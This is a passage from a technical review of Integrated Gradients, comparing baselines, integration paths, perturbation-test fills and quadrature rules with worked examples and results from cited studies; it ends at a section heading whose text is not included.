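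There is less evidence for the opposite-class baseline. Vu and colleagues argue for it but do not compare it with another baseline, because every path method in their experiments uses the same opposite-class patches. Their test also starts from opposite-class patches and replaces them with the slide's own patches, highest attribution first, to see how soon the classifier classifies the slide correctly. On breast cancer slides with one of their two classifiers, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients both scored 0.891, and the plain gradient, which has no baseline, scored 0.893. Across all six tumour classes and both classifiers, Integrated Gradients stayed within 0.01 of the plain gradient.

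Their own method did better, with 0.950 in the breast cancer comparison, but it explains a different quantity, the squared distance between the input's logits and the baseline's. Since all the path methods used the same baseline, the gain cannot come from the baseline alone.

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, found that changing the baseline had little effect on the ranking of electrodes in any round of cross-validation. They trained networks to detect depression from electrical recordings of the brain, made with 19 electrodes on 140 people. They then ran Integrated Gradients with 100 steps on 4,000 two-second segments, once with a zero baseline and once with an alternative. Their description of the method gives the alternative as Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, while their results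 refer to baselines specific to each person.

This agreement is unsurprising given the study's design. The researchers had standardised each channel, so a zero baseline is a flat line at the channel's mean, and noise with the training mean varies around that same line. They also averaged the absolute attributions over time, segments and people before ranking the electrodes, which would hide most differences between individual explanations. DeepSHAP, an attribution method that used 40 random training segments as its reference, agreed much less with the other methods, with rank correlations between 0.36 and 0.44, compared with 0.93 between Integrated Gradients and the closest alternative. The study cannot separate the effect of DeepSHAP's baselines from that of its other rules.

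The clearest numbers for photographs come from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They use a measure called DiffID, which combines a deletion test with its mirror image, an insertion test. The insertion test starts from an image with all its pixels removed and restores them in order of attribution, highest first. Each test yields the area under the curve of the network's confidence, and

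DiffID = insertion score − deletion score

A good ranking makes confidence rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion, so a higher DiffID is better. In the paper's main ImageNet results for the ResNet18 classifier, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scores 0.256 on insertion and 0.097 on deletion, which gives a DiffID of 0.159.

A separate comparison on 500 ImageNet photographs varied the baseline for Integrated Gradients and for two methods with other paths:

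| Method | Zero | Mean | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred one nearly doubles the DiffID of Integrated Gradients. No single baseline is best for all three methods, since each baseline in the table gives a different method its highest score. Kim and colleagues emphasise that their spectral path is less sensitive to the baseline, but its lead over the straight line also shrinks from 0.189 with the zero baseline to 0.010 with blur. So when paths are compared using only a black baseline, as they often are, an improvement may be attributed to a new path when a different baseline would have achieved it on its own.

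The choice of score affects DiffID too. For the spectral method, explaining the logit instead of the probability lowered DiffID in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by 0.129 on average. Yang and colleagues had found that path methods did better on logits in tests with planted triggers. One possible reason for the disagreement is that DiffID tracks the network's confidence, and so favours attributions of that confidence.

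### The tests need a baseline too

A deletion test, like Integrated Gradients, requires choosing a baseline value, because "removing" a pixel means replacing its value with another. Kim and colleagues do not state which value they used when comparing baselines.

The fill, the value that replaces a deleted feature, can decide the result of a deletion test even for a linear model. For example, F = x₁ + 3x₂ has a score of 2.4 at the input (0.9, 0.5). After both features are replaced, the score is the same whichever was replaced first, so the ranking that does better is the one whose first deletion lowers the score more.

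| Fill | Score after replacing x₁ | Score after replacing x₂ | Better first choice | Integrated Gradients with the fill as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | x₂ | 0.9 and 1.5 |
| 0.45 | 1.95 | 2.25 | x₁ | 0.45 and 0.15 |

With a fill of 0, the best-scoring ranking puts x₂ first, as does Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. With a fill of 0.45, both put x₁ first. The two rankings agree for every linear model, because replacing xᵢ with cᵢ lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient, and this is exactly the attribution from Integrated Gradients with c as its baseline. Each baseline therefore scores best on the test that fills with the same values, so the test cannot show which baseline is right. Deep networks are not linear, but the strong result for the blurred baseline on the blurred deletion test in 2020 is consistent with this pattern.

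In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a linear model and a test that sets removed features to 0, the best ranking orders the features by wᵢxᵢ. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give this order, as do occlusion, which hides one part of the input at a time, and RISE, which hides parts with many random masks. The paper states that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best if the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature.

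The sign in that second result appears to be reversed. Noise between 0 and 1 raises a feature by ½ on average and so changes the score by wᵢ/2. In the example above, applying noise to x₁ first raises the score to 2.9, while applying it to x₂ first raises the score to 3.9. Starting with x₁ therefore gives the lower curve, but the plain gradient ranks x₂ first. The conclusion about instability still holds, because the best order depends on the coefficients alone under noise and on the products wᵢxᵢ under a fill of 0.

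The same paper tests the effect on trained networks. The researchers ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, a standard image classifier. They used 11 fills, including constant colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled versions of the image's frequencies. The deletion rankings changed greatly from one fill to another, both for ResNet50 and for a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture.

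Insertion rankings were much more stable for ResNet50, but for a worrying reason. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of fill, and the researchers found that 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still out of distribution, measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Methods may therefore score well on insertion mainly by quickly making the image resemble the training data. The deletion score accumulates mostly on images that still resemble that data.

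Picard and colleagues tested the difference between the insertion and deletion scores with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods, and found its rankings as unstable as those of either score alone. An earlier study had found them stable, but according to Picard and colleagues it had used only fills that remove little information. Kim and colleagues call the same difference DiffID and describe it as cancelling the biases that come from modifying images. The DiffID values of 0.156, 0.272 and 0.304 come from one network and one unstated fill, so their order could change with a different fill.

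A better fill would remove the information in a pixel and leave an image that the network can process normally. None of the existing fills did both, because those that lowered the logits more also moved the image further out of distribution. Some fills were not even neutral, since ResNet50 assigned images containing only fill to particular classes with high confidence.

Filling the gap with realistic content from an image generator creates a different problem, because the generator can put back what the test deleted. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. When the test deletes the snow, the generator paints new snow in its place. The classifier's score then stays high, and an attribution map that correctly highlighted the snow looks wrong.

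Picard and colleagues propose a different fill for each network. They search for an image that makes all the activations just before the last layer 0, so that only the last layer's biases determine the logits. This fill removed more information than the others at a given distance from the training data. The images look very different from one network to the next, which supports the view that what counts as empty depends on the network. The experiment could not show whether rankings obtained with this fill are correct, because it had no true ranking to compare them with.

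### Networks whose reasoning is known

If researchers already know what a network relies on, they can check the attributions against that without needing a fill. In a small example, the 2020 article sets the brightness of the top left corner of each handwritten digit image according to the digit, from 0 for a zero to 255 for a nine. A network trained on these images reached over 99% accuracy, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. Expected Gradients highlighted the patch, while a simple edge detector, which ignores the network, highlighted the digit and looked more convincing.

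Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, go further and set every weight of their networks by hand. Each of the 14 networks detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms, in a molecule. Each was tested on more than five million molecules without its motif and on many with it, and none made a mistake. The atoms of the motif are therefore the correct explanation, and an attribution method should rank them above all other atoms.

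The design also represents missingness exactly. An atom whose features are all 0 can neither send nor receive information in these networks, so the result is the same as if the atom were absent. The zero baseline therefore represents an empty molecule, and its score is 0.

Even with this ideal baseline, Integrated Gradients was not always right. In the version of the networks whose last step multiplies together one term from each atom, it ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs, and none of the six other methods did so for more than two. In the other version, whose last step takes a maximum over the atoms, Integrated Gradients did so for only one motif. When a molecule contains several copies of the motif, a maximum passes the gradient to only one of them.

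Such a benchmark can prove that a method fails and trace the failure to its cause. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using it to rank methods, because it does not show how often the same failures occur in trained networks. It also can't help choose between black, mean and blur baselines for a photograph, where no value makes a pixel absent. Because the test adds up the absolute values of the attributions for each atom and checks only the order of the totals, it would miss attributions with the wrong sign or size.

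The failures themselves are instructive. For one motif, Integrated Gradients misranked atoms in about 15% of molecules. The network for this motif has to count the carbon atoms bonded to a nitrogen atom, and one of its units responds only when there are at least four. At position α on the straight line, the features of the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond between them have all shrunk to α times their real values. Each carbon therefore contributes α³, and with four carbons the unit computes

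ReLU(4α³ − 3)

The result stays at 0 until α reaches about 0.91, and is 1 for the real molecule. In one of the molecules, the fourth carbon does not belong to the motif. The network detects the motif with or without that carbon, because a separate group of units handles nitrogen atoms with three carbons. But when the carbon is only partly present, neither group responds properly and the prediction can fall to 0. The carbon's gradient spikes near the end of the line, at α of about 0.98, and the carbon gets a larger attribution than two atoms that belong to the motif.

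The researchers then used this insight to make the method fail on purpose, by rebuilding the network for another motif to include redundant calculations involving neighbouring atoms. Its predictions for real molecules were identical to those of the original, but Integrated Gradients now spread its attributions to atoms outside the motif. Implementation invariance applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, so this result does not violate it. The two networks agree when all atoms are whole but differ on inputs with fractions of atoms, which represent no real molecule but make up almost all of the straight line from the baseline to the input.

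## The path from baseline to input

Integrated Gradients evaluates the network at points between the baseline and the input, so its attributions depend on how the network behaves there, even if the integral were computed exactly. A partly present atom is an extreme case of this common problem.

### Inputs that never occur

An image classifier can score a half-faded photograph, but other models may not be able to score inputs partway along the path. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, studied a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the network looks up a learned embedding for each value. It has no embedding for 0.37 copies, so the score and gradient are undefined at such fractional points on the straight line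 from one person's genes to another's.

The usual remedy is to draw the line between the embeddings, where the rest of the network is defined. But this line still passes through combinations that no person's genes produce, and training does not directly constrain the network there. The researchers compared the line with a path that passes through the genotypes of real people. On average, the gradient was 2.5 times as long on the straight line, and its variance from step to step was almost ten times as large. The two paths ranked the variants quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.41 and 38% overlap in the top 100. The choice of path therefore strongly affects the ranking for this network, but these measurements cannot show which ranking is right.

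### Steep stretches

A short stretch with large gradients can supply nearly all of an attribution. Take the function

F(x₁, x₂) = 10(x₁ − x₂), cut off at 0 and 1

The score rises from 0 to 1 while x₁ − x₂ goes from 0 to 0.1, and it is flat everywhere else. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives these attributions:

| Input | Score | Part of the line where the score changes | x₁ | x₂ |
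|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | First 10% | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | First 20% | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 1 | All of it | 10 | −9 |

The line to the last input runs along the steep strip instead of crossing it, so it collects large attributions with opposite signs.

Salek and Enguehard found the same pattern in a small network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The network's output was almost flat except at the boundary. Points in the same flat region had nearly the same score, but their attributions differed widely when the line from the baseline ran mostly through the steep boundary. Salek and Enguehard regard this as an error, which is debatable for an input at the edge of the strip, such as (1, 0.9), because a small decrease in x₁ would lower its score. Still, an attribution of −9 is hard to interpret as a share of a score that stays between 0 and 1.

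Steep stretches can also look helpful. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) reports that, for one photograph, the gradients at α = 0.02 alone explained the classification very well. It therefore proposes concentrating on the part of the straight line where the score changes fastest. However, an input at α = 0.02 is 98% baseline and looks nothing like a training photograph. Anyone worried about unnatural inputs would want to give that stretch less weight, which is the opposite of what the paper proposes.

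### Saturated stretches

Integrated Gradients is meant to solve saturation by including the part of the line where the score rises, but it also includes the part where the score is flat. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much the flat part contributes. They used 2,500 ImageNet photographs, three classifiers, an all-zero baseline and 200 steps, and explained the logit of the labelled class.

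For each photograph they found the first position α* at which the logit had completed 90% of its rise, and split the integral there. By completeness, the attributions from the left part sum to 90% of the total change and those from the right part to 10%. Individual attributions in the right part can still be large if they cancel. The researchers compared the two parts by adding up the absolute values of the attributions in each:

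| Network | Average α* | Right part ÷ left part | Similarity of left part to full result | Similarity of right part to full result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The saturated part therefore contributed about twice as much in absolute terms, and the finished map resembled it more closely, as measured by the cosine between the two lists of attributions (1 means that they are proportional). Even when the split came at 99% of the rise, the saturated part was still larger for two of the three networks.

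Miglani and colleagues explain this mainly by the length of the saturated part, since gradients there are smaller but more numerous. The explanation fits Inception-v3, where the saturated part takes up 72% of the line, but fits VGG-19 less well, because the two parts are almost equally long there.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) offer a second reason in *Guided Integrated Gradients*. For an example photograph, the score barely changed along the line from about α = 0.3 onwards, yet the gradient remained large and was almost perpendicular to the line. They also point out that very close to any point on the line there are images with very high and very low scores, so the score must be steep in some direction. The perpendicular part of the gradient adds nothing to the sum over pixels, but it does change the attributions of individual pixels. These changes would average out over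 many steps if they varied at random, but in the example they were correlated from one step to the next.

Miglani and colleagues tested whether the saturated part makes the attributions worse. They set pixels to the baseline value, black or grey, in order of attribution, and compared removing the highest-ranked pixels first with removing the lowest-ranked first. A larger gap between the two curves means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 for the left part alone, 0.249 for the full integral and 0.157 for the right part. The order was the same for the other two networks. This is good evidence that the saturated part adds noise, though the test has the weakness described for deletion tests because it fills removed pixels with the baseline's own values.

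The researchers also suggest looking at the left part on its own, which they call Split Integrated Gradients. A change of variable shows that stopping the integral at α* gives exactly the ordinary Integrated Gradients attributions for the input x′ + α*(x − x′). For Inception-v3, this input is a copy of the photograph faded about 72% of the way to the baseline. The attributions may be cleaner, but they explain the network's response to the faded copy rather than to the original photograph.

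The noise along the path also depends on whether the score being explained is a logit or a probability. The gradient of a probability contains the logit's gradient multiplied by y(1 − y), where y is the probability. At y = 0.99 this factor is about 0.01, so explaining the probability can remove most of the noise from a stretch of the path where the logit's gradient is noisy. At y = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, and much of the noise remains.

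### Small changes to the input

When the input moves, the whole line swings with it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* limits how much the attributions can change as a result, provided that the gradient is well behaved. Suppose that the slope in feature i never exceeds M, that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the feature's range has width w. Moving the input by a small distance d has two effects:

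- The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ changes by at most d, which changes the attribution by at most Md.
- The point at position α moves by αd, so the slope there changes by at most Lαd. Since α averages ½, this changes the attribution by at most wLd/2.

The attribution is then Lipschitz in the input, with a constant of at most M + wL/2.

A network with ReLU or max units has no such L, because its slope jumps at every kink, and Integrated Gradients may then fail to be Lipschitz. For max(x₁, x₂), for example, an arbitrarily small step across the diagonal moves all the credit from one variable to the other. Smoothing the kinks restores the guarantee, but L grows with the sharpness of the smoothed kink, so the bound soon becomes useless.

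The theorem shows that large jumps are possible, but they need not be common. Miglani and colleagues give some idea of the size of the effect in trained networks. They added random noise of at most 0.05 to each normalised pixel value and kept the largest change in the attributions among ten tries. Although the noise was not designed to disrupt the attributions, the change was large relative to the length of the attribution vector, at 57% for Inception-v3, 81% for ResNet-50 and 71% for VGG-19.

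### Blurring instead of fading

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) introduced Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path starts from a copy of the input image blurred so heavily that it carries no information. The blur then decreases until the original image appears. The blurred copy serves as the baseline, so the user only has to choose the maximum blur.

A pixel can brighten and then darken again as the image sharpens, so it can receive a nonzero attribution even if it has the same value in the blurred image and the original. On a straight-line path, the attribution of such a pixel would always be zero.

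The size of the improvement depends on the test. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well attributions separate the pixels of a human-marked object from the rest of the image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet with Inception-v2, Blur Integrated Gradients scored 0.662 and the straight line 0.655. Kim and colleagues found a much larger gain for ResNet18 on DiffID, the difference between insertion and deletion scores, from 0.159 to 0.312. But a straight line from a blurred baseline reached 0.304 in their separate comparison of baselines, so most of the gain may come from where the path starts.

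### From coarse structure to fine detail

Kim and colleagues propose Spectral Integrated Gradients, which keeps the black baseline but changes the order in which the picture appears. For each colour channel, the method treats the difference between input and baseline as a table of numbers. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to write the table as a sum of simple patterns, each formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. Large patterns tend to hold the broad structure of a photograph, and small ones its texture and noise.

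The path adds the patterns from largest to smallest, with some overlap. If σ₁ is the size of the largest pattern and σᵢ that of pattern i, then pattern i starts to appear at

sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω. Kim and colleagues use ω = 0.4. The largest pattern then appears between 0 and 0.4, one half as large between 0.3 and 0.7, and the tiniest between about 0.6 and 1. With ω = 1, all the patterns grow together and the path is the straight line.

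The spectral path violates symmetry preservation, although the paper presents the method as keeping all the axiomatic guarantees of Integrated Gradients. In a picture of four pixels, with 1 and 1 in the top row, 1 and 0 in the bottom row, and a black baseline, the two top pixels begin and end equal but have reached about 1.16 and 0.74 when the largest pattern is complete. If the score is their product, the path gives them unequal attributions of about 0.28 and 0.72. Kim and colleagues prove a different symmetry, which concerns rotations and reflections of the whole picture. The black pixel rises to about 0.4 along the path and returns to 0. That could help with black objects on a black baseline, but it also means that a pixel's attribution depends on unrelated patterns elsewhere in the picture.

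In tests on three datasets with three networks each, the spectral path had the highest DiffID of ten methods in seven of the nine combinations, and it took only 16% longer than the straight line. It also did best when the researchers replaced the top-ranked pixels and retrained the network from scratch. In a small trial on text, however, it came close to ordinary Integrated Gradients only when ω was large enough to make the path nearly straight, so the benefit seems to come from a property of photographs.

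### Letting the gradients choose the path

Guided Integrated Gradients lets the network decide which pixels change first. Kapishnikov and colleagues build the path as follows:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest slopes, ignoring sign.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the input, and add slope times movement to their attributions.
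4. Compute the gradient again at the new point and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

The path therefore changes each pixel when doing so has little effect on the score. To keep the path close to the straight line from baseline to input, the user can set anchors, which are points on that line that the path must pass through. The more anchors the user sets, the closer the method comes to ordinary Integrated Gradients.

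The attributions still sum to F(x) − F(x′), but linearity is lost. The researchers leave that property for further study, and a small example settles it. Take baseline (0, 0), input (1, 1) and two functions that share the term x₁x₂:

| Function | Which feature moves first | Guided attributions | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ + 3x₂ | x₁, with a slope of 0 | 0 and 4 | 0.5 and 3.5 |
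| x₁x₂ + 3x₁ | x₂, with a slope of 0 | 4 and 0 | 3.5 and 0.5 |

The linear term accounts for 3 in each row. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) for the product x₁x₂ in the first row and (1, 0) in the second, so no single attribution for the product is consistent with both. Averaging two networks therefore does not, in general, average their guided attributions. The result also depends on units, since measuring a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius shrinks its slope and can make the path change it earlier.

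The guided path without anchors beat the straight line for all three ImageNet networks on the test of marked objects, with 0.712 against 0.655 for Inception-v2. It scored only 0.619 on 165 photographs of retinas, against 0.833 for the straight line and 0.643 for an edge detector that does not use the network. Twenty anchors raised its score to 0.863. The useful amount of freedom for the path evidently differs between tasks, and a user without marked lesions could not tell how many anchors to use.

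### Shortest paths

A geodesic is a shortest path under a chosen measure of length. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) measures length on a curved surface meant to contain the realistic images. The method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, and follows shortest paths among the images the codes can produce. Intermediate images should then look natural. To make this work, the researchers trained the classifier on the reconstructions, so the method does not directly explain a classifier already in use. Salek and Enguehard credit it with cleaner attribution maps and better resistance to deliberate manipulation.

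Geodesic Integrated Gradients measures a path's length using the network being explained. Its definition counts only changes in the score along the path, which is too weak to determine which path to use. In the example with the steep strip, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.9) is already a shortest path, because the score climbs from 0 to 1 without falling back. This path gives attributions of 10 and −9. Raising x₁ first and then x₂ is equally short but gives attributions of 1 and 0.

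The algorithm for small problems does select between the paths, because it uses a different measure, the length of the gradient times the distance moved. By this measure, the straight line totals about 19 and the detour about 1.4. The algorithm samples many points, links each to its nearest neighbours, weights every link by this measure and finds the path with the lowest total.

With images there are too many dimensions to sample. For these, Salek and Enguehard start from the straight line and adjust its points, balancing closeness to the line against avoidance of steep regions. (The formula in the paper subtracts the steepness term, which would reward steep regions, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

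They tested the image version on 100 photographs by masking between 1% and 65% of the pixels and measuring the fall in the predicted probability. The average fall was 0.27 for the geodesic method, 0.21 for the straight line and 0.16 for a random ranking. Gradient × input, which needs only one gradient, also scored 0.21. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The geodesic method took about 14 minutes per photograph, roughly 840 times as long as the straight line.

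### Following the prediction

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) builds a path from the input towards an image about which the classifier is completely undecided. The method first plans the path in terms of predictions. The square roots of a set of class probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares sum to 1. The method draws the shortest arc on that sphere from the current prediction to equal probabilities for all classes. With two classes and a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1, the halfway point is about 0.72 and 0.28.

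The method then looks for images that produce these predictions. At each step it changes the image to move the prediction towards the next point on the arc, while limiting the size of the change and favouring smooth changes over speckled ones. It multiplies the slope of the target logit by the change in the image at each step and adds up the products. At the end it reverses the sign, so that the attributions run from the endpoint to the input.

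This spares the user from choosing a baseline image, but the image where the search stops still serves as the baseline. Completeness holds relative to that image, whether or not the network is undecided about it. The image differs from one photograph to the next, so the attribution maps of two photographs are relative to different baselines.

Martino and Tschiatschek report their clearest gains on a measure of how well the size of the attributions tracks the network's confidence as pixels appear. FRInGe had the highest average of eleven methods on five of six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.577 for Blur Integrated Gradients and 0.443 for the straight line. FRInGe scored lower without its smoothness terms, so the geometry of predictions does not explain the whole gain. It was less sensitive than the straight line to small changes in the input on only two of the six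 networks.

On plain insertion and deletion, Blur Integrated Gradients beat all other existing methods. The researchers suggest that it did so because the test removes pixels by blurring them, much as the method does.

### Paths through observed data

The genetics study uses real inputs, so it doesn't need to model realistic ones. Niwarthana and colleagues link each person in the training data to the five people with the most similar variants. They then find the shortest chain of links from a healthy person, who serves as the baseline, to the patient. The path runs straight from one person's embeddings to the next person's, and the method averages the results over several healthy baselines. Between people, the path still passes through combinations that nobody has, but for shorter stretches at a time.

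A further rule requires everyone on the chain to match the patient and the baseline wherever those two have the same number of copies of a variant, so that such variants receive no attribution. The patient and the baseline differ on 612 of the 1,654 variants on average, so an intermediate person has to match both on more than 1,000. Hardly anyone in a study of 217 people should qualify, and the method then falls back on the direct line. The reported average of 4.1 links per chain is difficult to reconcile with so few eligible people.

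The researchers tested their method with two kinds of deletion. The first replaces each variant separately, which favours methods that treat variants as independent. The second replaces the whole genotype with that of the most similar real person, which favours their own method. The path through people did better than the straight line on both, scoring 0.39 against 0.48 on the first and 0.35 against 0.47 on the second (lower is better). A version of SHAP that draws its replacement values from real people tied with the path through people on the first.

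A more informative test used artificial disease labels. The researchers kept real patterns of correlation between variants, chose 30 variants to cause the disease, trained networks on the result and checked how well each method recovered the 30. Scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing scores 0.018:

| Effects of the variants | People in the training data | Straight line | Path through people |
|---|---|---|---|
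| Interacting | 200 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Interacting | 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Simply additive | 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

### Does a better path give a truer attribution?

The last row of that table is expected, because if a score is a sum of functions of one feature each, F = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), then every path gives feature i exactly fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). Paths can differ only in how they divide interactions, the parts of the score that depend on several features jointly. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), monotone paths can produce any division from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and all of these divisions satisfy completeness. Completeness therefore gives no reason to prefer one path over another, and the function alone does not determine which division is correct.

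Papers that propose new paths often argue instead that their paths reduce noise. Kapishnikov and colleagues define noise as the sum of the absolute contributions along the path, and look for a path that makes this sum small. Their method is therefore designed to produce a cleaner map. Some of the contributions it avoids may be spurious, but in the x₁x₂ + 3x₂ example the guided path also removes credit from a feature that the product depends on.

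Two of the tests designed to avoid this circularity are too easy to pass. Kapishnikov and colleagues followed random loops that start and end at the same photograph, arguing that each pixel's attributions around a loop should add up to 0. The guided path reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.6 to 5.2. But a method that ignores the path and divides each change in score equally among all pixels would have no error. In Salek and Enguehard's main test on the crescents, a method does well if the points with the largest total attribution, ignoring signs, belong to the class being explained. Equal division would also do almost perfectly on this test.

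That leaves perturbation tests as the usual evidence, and these disagree with each other. The comparison by Kim and colleagues covers most of the image methods, along with *IG2* (2024), which uses gradients to construct both a path and a baseline:

| Path | DiffID, ImageNet and ResNet18 | Better than the straight line, out of 9 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | |
| Manifold | 0.160 | 2 |
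| IG2 | 0.182 | 6 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 6 |
| Blur | 0.312 | 8 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 9 |

The guided path scores higher than the straight line on all three networks for ImageNet but lower on two of three for photographs of pets. Salek and Enguehard also found it slightly worse than the straight line, at 0.20 against 0.21. IG2 scores higher than the straight line on ImageNet and pets but much lower on flowers, at 0.019 against 0.177 with ResNet18. The blurred path and IG2 start from different baselines, so their results do not show the effect of the path alone. Kim and colleagues caution that their path is optimal only in how it rebuilds the picture, which does not make its attributions faithful.

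The planted variants are the best evidence that a path can help, because the researchers knew in advance which variants caused the disease and predicted that additive effects would show no difference. But the test measures whether a method finds the causes of the disease, and a network may rely on correlated variants instead. The test therefore supports only the narrower claim that a path close to real examples can recover more of what the network has learned from the data when features interact and the data are dense enough.

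### The case for the straight line

The straight line is no more correct than the other paths, but it has practical advantages because it depends only on the baseline and the input. Two people who explain the same score from the same baseline get the same attributions if they compute the integral exactly. The attributions of two networks are also comparable, because they come from the same intermediate inputs. If the path depends on the network, the attributions are no longer comparable in this way, and they usually don't satisfy linearity either.

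The straight line also has fewer settings to adjust. The alternatives require choices such as the number of anchors, the amount of overlap or the strength of smoothing. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned their method separately for each network, using insertion and deletion scores among other measures. Few users have a reliable measure to tune against, and a user who tries settings until the map looks right may get a map that only reflects their own expectations.

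Failures of the straight-line path are also relatively easy to detect. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the score and the size of the gradient along the line, which reveals a long saturated stretch or a sudden spike. Since the intermediate inputs are known in advance, the computer can evaluate them all in parallel, whereas the guided path requires computing each step before finding the next.

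For photographs, it is sensible to make this plot first, then try a second baseline, and only then consider another path. The spectral path is the strongest candidate so far because it takes little compute and does not depend on the network, but its lead almost disappeared when both methods started from a blurred image. The case for another path is much stronger for data such as genotypes, where the points between baseline and input on the straight line have no meaning and may not be valid inputs to the network.

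## Replacing the integral with a finite sum

The baseline and the path are matters of judgement, but once a user has fixed them, each attribution has one exact value. Software usually approximates that value, because the gradient of a deep network along the line seldom has a formula that can be integrated. It evaluates the gradient at a finite number of steps and adds up the results:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × Σₖ wₖ × ∂F(x′ + αₖ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

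Each αₖ is a position on the line, and wₖ is the weight of the gradient there. One gradient computation returns the slopes for all features at once, so the number of gradient computations depends on the number of steps m, not on the number of pixels. A quadrature rule is a method for choosing the points and weights, and the discretisation error is the difference between its result and the exact attribution.

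### Five quadrature rules

Captum offers five rules:

| Rule | Points αₖ | Weights wₖ |
|---|---|---|
| Left endpoint | (k − 1)/m, for k = 1 to m | 1/m |
| Right endpoint | k/m, for k = 1 to m | 1/m |
| Midpoint | (k − ½)/m, for k = 1 to m | 1/m |
| Trapezoidal | k/m, for k = 0 to m | 1/m, but 1/(2m) at both ends |
| Gauss–Legendre | (1 + ξₖ)/2, for k = 1 to m | 1/((1 − ξₖ²) × P′ₘ(ξₖ)²) |

The left, right and midpoint Riemann sums divide the line into m equal intervals and take one gradient in each, at the left end, the right end or the midpoint. The trapezoidal rule averages the left and right sums, so it needs m + 1 gradients.

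Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses unevenly spaced points. The ξₖ are the m roots of the Legendre polynomial Pₘ, which all lie between −1 and 1, and P′ₘ is its derivative. For m = 2 the polynomial is (3ξ² − 1)/2 and its roots are ±1/√3, so the points on the line are about 0.211 and 0.789, each with a weight of ½. For m = 3 the points are about 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, with weights of 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18. *A Scalable Nonparametric Continuous-Time Survival Model through Numerical Quadrature* (2026) explains that these points and weights make the m-point rule exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. Captum uses Gauss–Legendre by default, with 50 points.

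The weights of a rule should add up to 1, or the sum will be wrong even for a linear model, whose gradient is constant. The trapezoidal option in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods*, which Seldon copied from Captum, violates this. It places n points 1/(n − 1) apart but bases their weights on 1/n, so the weights add up to (n − 1)/n. With 50 points, every attribution for a linear model is 2% too small, whereas a correct trapezoidal rule would have no error.

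### A smooth example

The heated wire, F = x₁x₂², shows how the rules differ on a smooth function. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), its slopes are α² for the resistance and 2α² for the current, and the exact attributions of ⅓ and ⅔ add up to 1. The rules give these totals:

| Rule | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left endpoint | 0 | 0.855 | 0.970 |
| Right endpoint | 3 | 1.155 | 1.030 |
| Midpoint | 0.75 | 0.9975 | 0.9999 |
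| Trapezoidal | 1.5 | 1.005 | 1.0002 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

With one step, the right-endpoint rule uses only the gradient at the input, so it equals gradient × input and gives three times the correct total. With any number of steps, the right-endpoint rule is too high here because the slopes rise along the line and it uses the highest slope in each interval. The left-endpoint rule uses the lowest slope and is always too low. The trapezoidal rule averages the two, which cancels most of the error, so it is much more accurate with only one extra gradient.

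Gauss–Legendre needs only two points to be exact here, because the slopes are polynomials of degree 2 and two points are enough for any degree up to 3. The squares of the points, 0.211 and 0.789, are about 0.045 and 0.622, and their average is ⅓, the correct attribution for the resistance.

### The error bound for the right-endpoint rule

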